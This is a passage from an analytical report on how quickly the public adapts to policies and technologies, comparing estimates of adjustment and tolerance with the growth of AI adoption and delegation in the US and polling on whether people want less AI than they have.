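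Each survey questioned different people, so those who saw no effect in 2011 are not the same people who expected none in 2005. Eliasson calculated how support would have moved if only the sizes of the groups had changed, and this accounted for a small part of the rise. But an earlier paper, *The Stockholm congestion charges*, concluded that the strong public support was based on the actual and perceived effects on traffic, along with environmental and political attitudes. Both findings can be right, because belief in the benefits separates supporters from opponents in any one year but doesn't explain why nearly every group became more favourable.

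Eliasson says no single explanation is conclusive, but one he considers is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. On this account, drivers at first valued the time they might save at less than the fee. Once the charge was in place, abolishing it would have meant losing that time, and they valued the loss at more than the fee. This is adaptation in the model's sense, because the preferred policy moves towards the existing policy.

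However, news coverage and the parties' positions were changing at the same time. The share of newspaper articles that were positive about the charge rose from 3% to 42%, and Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues found in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* that coverage and public attitudes shifted together. The liberal and conservative parties that had fought the charge promised to respect the referendum, brought the charge back and came to like the revenue, and eventually no party wanted to abolish it. People who follow their party could have come to support the charge without getting used to it.

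Attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no congestion charge, resembled Stockholm's before its trial, so a general change in public mood is a less likely explanation for the shift in Stockholm. Of the many factors that Eliasson and a colleague compared, only Stockholm's experience of a working charge could explain the difference. But that experience included the politics around the charge as well as driving under it, so driving may not account for the whole shift.

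People also forget that their opinions have changed. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same period, only 13% said so, although the share intending to vote yes had risen by 19 points. Asking people whether they have become more positive about something will therefore undercount those who have.

People also don't keep a clear picture of what came before. Eliasson notes that each year 20 to 25% of the workforce change jobs or start work and 15 to 20% of the population move home, so fewer and fewer people have a relevant "before" to compare with. If these events happened to people independently and at random, 32 to 40% of people would lose their old comparison each year, which corresponds to an annual rate of 0.4 to 0.5. The true rate is probably lower, because some people move repeatedly and others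 stay put. Still, it is many times faster than the 0.02 a year at which an anchor would weaken if people lost it only by dying.

A later drop in support suggests that Stockholm's residents had adapted to a particular charge and had not simply stopped caring. According to *Long‑Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges*, support slipped slightly in Stockholm and in Gothenburg, which introduced its own charge in 2013, after each system was revised. Stockholm's politicians had agreed in 2013 to raise the charge substantially. If the public's preferred level had settled at the old charge, we would expect people to object to a higher one, at least for a while. But the drop was small, and people may have disliked other parts of the revisions.

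### How many years of weather count as normal?

Weather offers a cleaner test than policy of how people get used to change, because people don't choose the weather and can't come to accept it by learning that it was good policy. Frances Moore of the University of California, Davis, led a study of more than 2 billion social media posts that Americans wrote between 2014 and 2016. Her team measured how much people posted about the weather when temperatures were unusual for their county, and how that changed when the same temperatures recurred. *Tweets show how we normalize a changing climate* (Hosansky 2019) reports that people judge what is normal by the weather of the previous two to eight years.

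Climate Central (2019), an American organisation that reports on climate science, used the method developed by Moore's team to describe how cold a recent winter would have felt. It compared that winter with a weighted average of the winters two to eight years earlier, taking the weights from the team's estimates.

Under the adjustment rule, the levels that shape people's preferences have an average age of 1/a years. If every year from two to eight years back counted equally, the average age would be five years and a would be 0.2, the value in the running example. The value of a would be about 0.5 if almost all the weight fell on the most recent of those years, and about 0.125 if almost all of it fell on the oldest. The match with the running example is a coincidence, but it means 0.2 is not an absurd value.

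With equal weights, people's idea of normal would not move for about two years after a sudden jump, but would catch up completely by the eighth. Under the simple rule, it starts moving at once but never fully catches up. If the rise is steady, both versions eventually produce the same gap.

Moore's team found something else that makes 0.2 hard to use as it stands. Extreme temperatures drew less comment after a few years, yet they depressed the mood of people's posts as much as before. What people regarded as remarkable had changed, but what they liked had not. If delegation worked the same way, the public would stop complaining about a level of AI it still disliked. The preferred level would have stayed where it was, and the gap would be as wide as ever. A falling number of complaints would then measure how fast people lose interest, which may be much faster than they adapt. (The authors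 of the posts were also Twitter users, who are not a sample of the public.)

### How large a gap do people tolerate?

None of the spending polls, the Stockholm surveys or the weather study measures θ directly. To do that, a pollster would have to ask people how much of an activity they want and how much they think there is, then record the gap between the two answers when people start writing to legislators, changing their votes or refusing to buy.

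The nearest idea to θ in political science is James Stimson's "zone of acquiescence", the range of policies that the public accepts as about right. If the preferred level is in the middle of the zone, θ is roughly half the zone's width.

The share of Wlezien's respondents who answered "about the right amount", 25 to 50%, gives a rough guess at that width. Suppose people's preferred levels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s points, policy sits at the middle of the curve, and everyone answers "about right" when policy is within h points of their own preference. Then h must be 0.32s for 25% to answer this way and 0.67s for 50%. If s is 20 points, h is between 6 and 13 points. If s could be anything from 10 to 30 points, h could be anything from 3 to 20.

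When policy is off-centre, fewer people have preferences near it, so the same answers imply a larger h. Tolerance is also likely to be larger than h, because telling a pollster "too much" takes less effort than pressing for a law. But some people choose the middle answer because they have no opinion, which makes h look larger than it is. This calculation is new to this report, and its weakest part is s, which cannot be estimated from "too much, too little" survey questions.

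The same assumptions show what a poll would look like as the gap grows. Take s as 20 and h as 10:

| Opinion gap, points | "Too much" | "About right" | "Too little" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 5 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 10 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| 15 | 60% | 30% | 11% |

When the gap reaches h, the median citizen starts to complain and half of the public says "too much". But two in five already say so at half that gap. The share grows smoothly as the gap widens, so the gap at which a correction begins depends on how many people must complain to trigger it.

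The value of θ depends on institutions as well as on opinion. In late 2005, two thirds of Stockholm residents with an opinion opposed the congestion charge, but the trial went ahead because a small party had made it a condition of supporting the government. In September 2006, a bare majority in a referendum could have ended the charge, so stopping it took far less opposition than it had the year before. There is probably no single value of θ for all countries and issues.

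### Does a slow change get past people because it is slow?

Some psychologists have claimed that people fail to notice a gradual change even when they would reject the end result. If so, a slow change would escape objection even if the public's preferences stayed fixed. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, reported four experiments supporting this claim, but Bazerman has since disowned the paper.

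In the basic experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar containing about 10 dollars in pennies. In each of 16 rounds, they saw someone's estimate of the amount and decided whether to approve it. To approve, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed the estimate was within 10% of the truth. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to 14 dollars in the eleventh, while for the other half they rose by 40 cents a round and reached 14 dollars in the eleventh. From then on, both groups saw identical estimates.

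Approvers received 4% of every estimate they passed, but a computer checked one round in ten and fined them 5 dollars if they had passed a bad one. Passing a bad 14-dollar estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in fines, so approvers had little incentive to do it. The later experiments varied this payment. The table shows the share of inflated estimates that people approved in rounds 11 to 16, or in rounds 11 and 12 for the second experiment.

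| Experiment | People | How approvers were paid | Approval after small steps | Approval after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of the estimate, risk of a fine | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Same | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | Same | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | Fixed fee | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | One dollar for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

In the second experiment, people made their own estimates of the jar after the twelfth round. These averaged $11.14 among those who had seen small steps and $10.23 among those who had seen the jump, so most of them did not believe the $14 figures they had been approving. In the third experiment, people who had seen small steps decided faster and turned fewer word fragments into words such as "fraud". Gino and Bazerman took this as a sign that the ethical question had not occurred to them.

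The design leaves another explanation open, because the groups differed in exposure as well as in speed. By round 11, the small-steps group had seen nine inflated estimates and the other group had seen none. Someone who follows the ordinary adjustment rule, closing 5% of the gap each round, would estimate the jar's value at about 11.10 dollars after twelve rounds of small steps and 10.39 after the jump. Those figures are close to the reported ones, so ordinary adjustment could explain the result even if people are not especially bad at noticing slow change.

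The effect itself is doubtful. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on the Many Co-Authors page for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, which records where the paper's data came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study that did not confirm the original result. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had the raw data and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* also lists one failed replication, which may be the same one. The approval rates in the table therefore can't serve as estimates of how much slowness helps, although a single failed replication does not prove that the effect is zero.

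Research on people's own cheating is divided too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people whose opportunities to cheat grew step by step cheated at twice the rate of others. Jacobs's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports on four experiments that provide evidence against the idea that people become corrupt gradually. Neither article covers what people accept from others, which is closer to how a public judges banks or employers.

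A rate threshold is still possible, because it requires only that people adapt and tolerate some gap. However, it has lost its most direct experimental support. The Stockholm surveys and the weather study both suggest that people adjust to a change within a few years, but neither compares slow and fast versions of the same change.

### Plausible ranges

The speed of adjustment seems to depend on what people are adjusting to. East Germans' views on the state needed one to two generations to converge on West German ones, which implies an a between 0.05 and 0.1 a year if a generation is 30 years and convergence means closing 95% of the gap. Stockholm's residents took a few months to accept a single, visible road charge. Delegating many kinds of work at once probably falls somewhere between these cases, and 0.05 to 0.5 a year is a reasonable working range for a. With a tolerance of 3 to 20 points,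 the threshold aθ could be anywhere from 0.15 to 10 points a year.

| Quantity | Range | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 to 1.3 per year | Stockholm opponents who came round, from Eliasson's surveys | Leaves out the 32% still opposed; parties and newspapers changed sides too |
| a | 0.14 per year | All Stockholm opponents, same surveys | Assumes one steady rate, which the surveys contradict |
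| a | 0.125 to 0.5 per year | Weather of the past two to eight years, from Hosansky and Climate Central | Measures what people remark on, not what they want |
| a | 0.05 to 0.1 per year | East German views on the role of the state | Concerns deep attitudes; includes generational replacement |
| θ | 3 to 20 points, possibly more | "About right" answers in Wlezien's spending polls | Depends on an assumed spread of preferences; complaining to a pollster is not pressing for a law |
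| Extra effect of slowness | No usable figure | Gino and Bazerman's penny jars | Failed replication; one of the two authors has disowned the claims |

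## How fast is delegation to AI growing?

Based on the evidence on adaptation and tolerance, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.15 to 10 percentage points a year. Published figures on the spread of AI often give percentage growth instead, so we have to convert them to points to compare them with the threshold. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, calculates that the share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. That was a rise of 3.9 points, from about 5.7% of firms to 9.6%.

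It also matters whether people have handed AI a task or a decision. When software drafts a loan recommendation and an officer checks and signs it, AI is doing a task the officer used to do, but when software refuses an applicant and no person looks at the file, AI is making the decision. Most of the good statistics cover only the use of AI, which is not in itself delegation.

### Firms that use AI

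Every two weeks, about 20,000 American businesses tell the Census Bureau whether they use AI. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether they used it "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later, or about 3 percentage points a year.

The Bureau then began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. In manufacturing it more than doubled. Most of the jump must come from the wording, since firms can't have changed that much in a few weeks. The share under the new question rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to July 2026, or 6 points a year. Comparing July 2026 with September 2025 gives about 15 points a year, which is far too high because it includes the jump from the new wording.

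Even that speed is a rough estimate. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use stayed between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. An error of one point at either end of the eight months would change the estimated speed by 1.5 points a year.

Firms' plans suggest a similar speed. Between December and May, the share expecting to use AI within six months was about 3 points higher than the share already using it, which again gives 6 points a year. These plans have been fairly accurate so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on extra questions in the same survey, reports that around the turn of the year firms expected 22% adoption within six months, and the Bureau found 22% adoption in July.

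These figures are percentages of firms, so a firm where one employee drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that runs every application through a model. Among the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. Adoption is higher in large firms, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the 18% to 32%. In finance, the share of firms using AI rose by 9.3 percentage points in the year to September 2025, more than twice the rise for all firms.

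### People who use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), the share of workers who use it for their job rises from 33.3% in August 2024 to 45.2% in May 2026, or 6.8 percentage points a year. The share fell to 40.5% in the next survey, in August 2026 (Harvard University, *GenAI Adoption Tracker*), so the average rise over the two years was 3.6 points a year.

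A fall of nearly 5 points in one quarter is hard to explain by chance when each survey includes about 3,500 workers, although an online survey is noisier than the simple random sample this assumes. The fall doesn't look seasonal either, since use rose between May and August of 2025. But people have mistaken a bad quarter for the end of growth before. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* collected several signs of stagnation in late 2025, including a survey by Jon Hartley and colleagues in which generative AI use at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Bick and colleagues' data then showed use at work rising by 4.5 points between November and May.

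The polling company Gallup finds more users and faster growth. It counts as a user anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Its figure rose from 21% in the second quarter of 2023 (Tom's Hardware, 2026) to 52% three years later (Kemp, 2026, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*).

The table shows the main series as yearly rates of change. The figures for adults come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) and the Harvard tracker. Gallup's figures for August 2025 come from *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025), and those for August 2026 come from *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine *Exame*.

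| Who counts as a user | Start | End | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3%, August 2024 | 45.2%, May 2026 | 6.8 |
| The same | 33.3%, August 2024 | 40.5%, August 2026 | 3.6 |
| Adults who use generative AI for any purpose | 44.6%, August 2024 | 61.8%, May 2026 | 9.8 |
| The same | 44.6%, August 2024 | 60.8%, August 2026 | 8.1 |
| Workers who use AI at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 21%, spring 2023 | 52%, spring 2026 | 10.3 |
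| Workers who use AI at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 23%, August 2025 | 32%, August 2026 | 9 |
| Workers who use AI daily (Gallup) | 10%, August 2025 | 16%, August 2026 | 6 |

Gallup found that frequent and daily use rose slightly over the summer of 2026, while Bick and colleagues found fewer users overall. Both could be right if occasional users stopped and regular users continued. However, Exame also reports that the share of all working hours in which people used generative AI fell from 6.3% to 5.3%, which is hard to reconcile with more people using it every day. One of the surveys may have drawn an unusual sample. Until the next few rounds are out, any estimate from about 3 to 10 points a year is reasonable for the growth of AI use at work.

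### Faster than the personal computer?

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared how fast technologies spread, counting the years from each one's first mass-market product. By late 2024, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the personal computer had. Counting use at home as well, it had spread faster than either the PC or the internet. According to the Harvard tracker, generative AI had reached about 44% of workers by August 2026, in a third of the time the PC took.

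If we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, generative AI took a little over three years to reach 44%, or about 13 percentage points a year. PCs took about ten years to reach the same level, or a little over 4 points a year. Early adoption of the two was similar, so growth in PC use must have slowed much more after the first few years.

Growth in the use of generative AI at work slowed too. If hardly anyone used it before ChatGPT, use rose by about 19 percentage points a year up to August 2024, then by 6.8 points a year over the next 21 months. Unlike the logistic curve described earlier, this series does not start slowly. That may be partly because people could use chatbots on machines they already had, whereas employers had to buy PCs. Similarly, in Grübler's history, technologies that needed new networks took decades longer to spread than cars.

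The comparison covers only how many people use a technology. It says nothing about how much of their work goes through it.

### How much of the work is involved?

In August 2026, workers reported spending 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI and saving time equal to 2.1% of all hours. If the share of hours spent using it was close to zero when ChatGPT appeared, that share has risen by about 1.4 percentage points a year on average, or 1.8 using the higher figure from the second quarter. Both rates are several times slower than the growth in the number of users.

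Computer monitoring data also suggest light use. Exame reports that ActivTrak, which sells monitoring software, analysed 443 million hours of work in 1,111 organisations. Among people who used AI tools, 57% spent less than 1% of their hours in them. The data cover only ActivTrak's customers and record time in the tools, whereas the survey relies on memory, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

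The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) measures AI use by task. Between August 2025 and May 2026, researchers asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, as listed in a government database, they performed, and which of those AI regularly helped with. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people who perform them use AI. The share exceeds half for fewer than 3% of tasks and is highest, at 61.3%, for reading documents for technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect specimens from patients.

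People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which the researchers think reflects learning. The amount of work involving AI could therefore keep growing after the number of users levels off.

The share of work hours spent using AI still doesn't measure delegation. It includes hours in which the worker does most of the thinking and the AI tidies the prose. It also misses the most complete delegation, because nobody spends any time on a task that software handles from start to finish. If a bank replaced its loan officers with a model, the hours its remaining staff spent using AI might not change.

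### Work that AI does

Software companies report the fastest growth, using figures about their own code that outsiders cannot check. Google says AI wrote 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, so the second 25-point rise took about half as long as the first. Anthropic says its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

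| Company's own measure | Start | End | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: share of new code written by AI | 25%, October 2024 | 75%, April 2026 | 33 |
| Anthropic: share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | About 60 |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | About 50 |

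Google said in 2024 that its engineers reviewed and accepted the code AI wrote, so AI was doing the work but a person still made the final decision. AI's share of code can also exaggerate how much work people have delegated. If an engineer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system starts adding 300 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share rises from zero to 75%, even though the engineer still writes 100 lines.

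Both companies also sell AI and gain from showing that it works on their own products. Anthropic's two rows describe a company whose staff build the tool and use it all day. Other kinds of office work may follow the same path, but the speeds at these firms are weak evidence of how fast delegation is growing in hospitals or insurers today.

In the wider economy, 16% of workers who use AI use it to automate a process and 16% use it for help with coding, according to Gallup data reported by Kemp. About half of all workers use AI, so each group is about 8% of the workforce. Gallup's question doesn't measure how much of the process the AI takes over.

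### Decisions that nobody checks

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of research work is the closest thing to a time series on delegating decisions to AI. It concerns who directs the research, not just who writes the code, though humans still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The growth rate of 50 percentage points a year is based on two dates six months apart. At that rate, the share would reach 100% in about a year and a half.

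Data from outside the AI companies show how much people delegate to AI at one time, but rarely how fast that is growing. MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling firm Ipsos, in which half of small-business workers used AI at work. Of these, 64% used it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and 6% said they used it to automate workflows with minimal human involvement. That 6% is about 3% of all small-business workers. Even if the share was zero when ChatGPT appeared, it has grown by at most about one percentage point a year on average.

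In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses, but technical expertise remains* (2026) reports that the share using AI was 56% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. Only 18% used agentic AI, meaning software that carries out several steps towards a goal without a new instruction for each one. Owners who use such an agent may still approve every step, so even the 18% doesn't measure how many decisions go unchecked. The programme's graduates also use AI far more than ordinary firms, about 22% of which were using it that summer, according to the Census Bureau.

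These surveys would also miss a rise in AI's share of loan decisions. Lenders and employers used software to score applicants long before chatbots, and questions about generative AI exclude that software. The Census question includes it, but a bank that already answers yes would give the same answer after its model took over more of the refusals.

### What people can see

Personal use of AI is the easiest kind to see, because about six in ten working-age Americans use generative AI and the rest probably know someone who does. Employers' adoption is harder to see. One in five employees told Gallup that they did not know whether their organisation had integrated AI, and that share has been steady. Kemp takes this as a sign that the rise in reported adoption, from 41% to 47% in one quarter, was real and did not come from employees becoming better informed.

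Managers do not always know how much AI their workplaces use either. In the last four Census surveys of 2025, 10 to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" to the AI question. Allen cites early workplace surveys that found a good deal of AI use without management's knowledge or approval, although he doubts that it still distorts the statistics much. In the small-business survey, 19% of workers said employees exploring tools on their own had driven adoption, while 11% credited guidance from the organisation. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc, but full integration* (2026) adds that 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy for employees' use of it.

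Customers see even less, because someone who opens an app cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote its code, and a rejected applicant may get the same letter whoever made the decision. Google and Anthropic publish their figures, so the fastest changes are public, but mostly people who follow the industry know about them. For loans, hiring and insurance claims, people would have to rely on the firm to say what its software decides.

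In the model, people react to the level of AI they perceive, and they can overestimate how much AI is used while underestimating how much it decides. Someone who hears that 61% of adults use AI may imagine that it does a large part of the country's work, when workers use it in about 5% of their hours. The same person may not know that software turned down their loan.

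## Do people want less AI than they have, and has that changed policy?

People cannot object to a decision if they don't know that software made it, but they can tell pollsters what they think of AI in general. Some pollsters ask about it in the "too much, too little or about right" form that Wlezien used for spending. In September 2026 AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% said it was too fast and 8% too slow. Another 27% thought it was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

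Answers on regulation look similar. In a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Even among people who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said it had done too little.

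Neither question measures the opinion gap, G. The first is about the speed of the technology. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because of what companies might build next, but be content with how much work it does in their own office. The second applies Wlezien's relative preference to regulation, and someone may want rules against fake videos without wanting fewer automated loan decisions.

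The two polls do show how lopsided opinion is. If preferences again follow a bell curve and people answer "about right" when the current level is within a distance h of their own preference, the AP-NORC answers imply that AI is developing about 1.7h faster than the median person wants, and the Annenberg answers imply that regulation is about 1.8h below the median person's preference. These ratios don't depend on the spread of preferences, the weakest part of the earlier estimate of tolerance. But the tolerance, θ, is probably larger than h.

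Small differences in wording make polls on this question hard to compare. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63% also thought AI was advancing too quickly. Only 2% said too slowly, a quarter of AP-NORC's share, while 16% were not sure. An older poll is even harder to compare. In August 2023 YouGov, working for an institute that campaigns for AI regulation, found 72% in favour of slower development. That is 8 points more than the share who told AP-NORC three years later that AI was developing too fast, but it doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because YouGov asked what should happen, AP-NORC asked what is happening, and the two organisations recruit respondents differently. At most, the three polls show that a clear majority has thought AI was moving too fast since 2023.

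### Is the gap still widening?

Only a question repeated in the same words can show whether discontent is growing. The longest such series on AI comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The table, from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), gives the share of each age group who said they were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
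|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18 to 29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30 to 49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50 to 64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern jumped by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, and has barely moved since, although far more people now use AI. The simple model predicts this kind of plateau when AI use rises steadily.

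Overall concern has stayed flat, but since 2023 it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Each age group is only part of the sample, so any single year's figure is uncertain, but the share of the older group who are concerned has fallen in every survey since 2023. If people simply got used to AI by using it, concern should have fallen first among young adults, who use chatbots the most.

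Pew's question also allows explanations other than adaptation. Respondents say how the "increased use" of AI in daily life makes them feel (Pew Research Center, 2026), so a person who dislikes increases could give the same answer every year that use increases, whatever level they would prefer. And the question has only three answers, so someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened counts the same in both years.

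Other series have moved more. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The 2026 rise reversed most of the earlier decline, which had looked like the public getting used to AI. It came even though the share of people who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI had risen from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

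Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the sharpest deterioration in attitudes toward AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share who expected more good fell from 38% to 34%, and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, so much of the shift could have come from people making up their minds. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74% over the same period.

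Discontent has therefore been high since 2023. The best series shows little growth in it over the whole period, while two others show it growing in the past year. Neither pattern establishes whether the preferred level of AI is rising. Pew's plateau could appear either because the public adapted or because its answers reached the end of the scale. Half of Quinnipiac's respondents said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, against 8% who said it was slower, which suggests that most of the public does not yet treat rapid growth as normal.

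### What people want left to humans

To find how much AI people want, researchers have to ask who should make particular decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports two survey waves, one before the spread of generative AI and one after it. Respondents chose how much control people should keep in several situations, including medical diagnosis, hiring, stopping a therapy and releasing a prisoner. In the second wave, many fewer wanted AI to make the decision with a person there only to intervene. Hiring was a partial exception, as the share who chose an AI decision with human oversight rose from 17.7% to 20.1%.

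Support for human decisions with AI assistance held steadier overall but fell in the four situations just listed, where mistakes can do most harm. So the people who had moved away from AI decisions did not all switch to preferring AI advice. In these situations, the preferred level of AI seems to have fallen while actual use rose. Under the adjustment rule, this should happen only if people had wanted more AI than there was. It looks more like sensitisation, or like people learning what AI systems can do and deciding they didn't want to be subject to it. However, the second wave came soon after a sudden change, and two waves cannot show whether the shift will last.

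Quinnipiac's poll shows how low the preferred level of AI can be for decisions that no person checks. Asked to imagine that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% of respondents would rely on the tool alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. The poll also found that 80% would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program directly supervised them and assigned their tasks and schedule. The scan question comes close to separating tasks from decisions, because most people accept AI as a reader and hardly anyone accepts it as the only one. But it concerns the respondent's own scan, not the share of all scans that software should read.

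People's opinion of AI's abilities has improved more than their wish to use it. Gallup asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI did various tasks better or worse than people. The share who thought it worse fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice, and most of those who changed now think AI does these things about as well as people. Opinion of its hiring recommendations did not change. If people held back only because they thought AI incompetent, the preferred level should have risen along with these ratings. The scan answers suggest that they also care about things other than competence.

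Direct experience can change preferences quickly, at least in a narrow area. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), about 980 people talked with an AI every day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would rather discuss a personal issue with a human or an AI.

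| Kind of conversation | Preferred a human, first day | Preferred a human, after 28 days | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82.6% | 72.3% | -10.3 |
| Any topic | 80.5% | 75.1% | -5.4 |
| Non-personal | 83.1% | 81.6% | -1.5 |

Across all participants, the share who preferred a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The experiment is the most direct evidence that using AI raises the preferred level of AI, because it followed the same people over time and the researchers chose what each of them talked about. But the effect hardly spread from one use to another. People who spent a month talking to an AI about other things were almost as unwilling as before to confide in it. A customer who has become comfortable with a bank's chatbot may therefore be no more willing to let the bank's software refuse them a mortgage. The experiment lasted only a month, so it doesn't show how far the change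 would go or whether it would last.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that the share of people in Britain who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% between two surveys. The institute, a research body in London, ran the first survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the second for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which covered eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from the first. The amount of AI these people want depends on the rules in force, so a new law could close part of the gap between the AI they want and the AI they have without reducing the amount of AI.

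### Do people adapt as users but not as citizens?

Americans rate AI's effect on themselves more favorably than its effect on society. In an October 2026 ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, while 50% said it was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Other pollsters have found a similar difference with different wording. The table includes figures from Balara's *How do voters feel about AI?* (2025) and a University of Wisconsin–Madison web survey (2026).

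| Poll | What the figures count | Society | Self | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News, October 2026 | AI is bad | 57% | 49% | 8 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Effect over 20 years will be negative | 40% | 31% | 9 |
| Balara, November 2025 | AI is good | 37% | 50% | 13 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky | 48.6% | 34.7%, for "the average American" | 14 |

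One reading is that people get used to AI as users but keep their objections as citizens. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful for planning a holiday raises their preferred level of AI for that use, while their view of what AI should do in courts, armies or hiring stays the same. Their preference as a user could then determine whether they refuse to buy or work with AI, and their preference as a citizen could determine which laws they ask for. Private resistance would fade as people got used to the products, while political pressure continued.

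The polls fit the first half of this poorly. If users were adapting, personal judgements should improve over time, but in Quinnipiac's series the share expecting harm in their own daily lives rose by 11 points in a year. Adults under 30 are heavy users, and they are the most pessimistic about AI's effects on both society and themselves. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 48% of them expected AI to be bad for society and 37% expected it to be bad for them, compared with 37% and 28% of people aged 50 and over. They may have other reasons for pessimism, such as looking for a first job, but if use alone made people content, we would expect less pessimistic answers from them.

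Another, simpler explanation for the difference is that people may expect bad things to happen mostly to others, whether or not they use AI. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of those with a job worried that it would make their own obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at the university, said people seemed readier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. If this explains the difference, the difference would have existed before anyone had a chatbot. To separate the two explanations, a pollster would have to follow the same people from before they started using AI, as the 28-day experiment did, and also ask them about society.

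The worry closest to delegation in the ABC poll is also about society. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, as did 62% of respondents overall and 67% of those under 50. These respondents can't be content with any level of delegation that they think would cause this, but the question doesn't show what level that would be.

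### How much AI matters to voters

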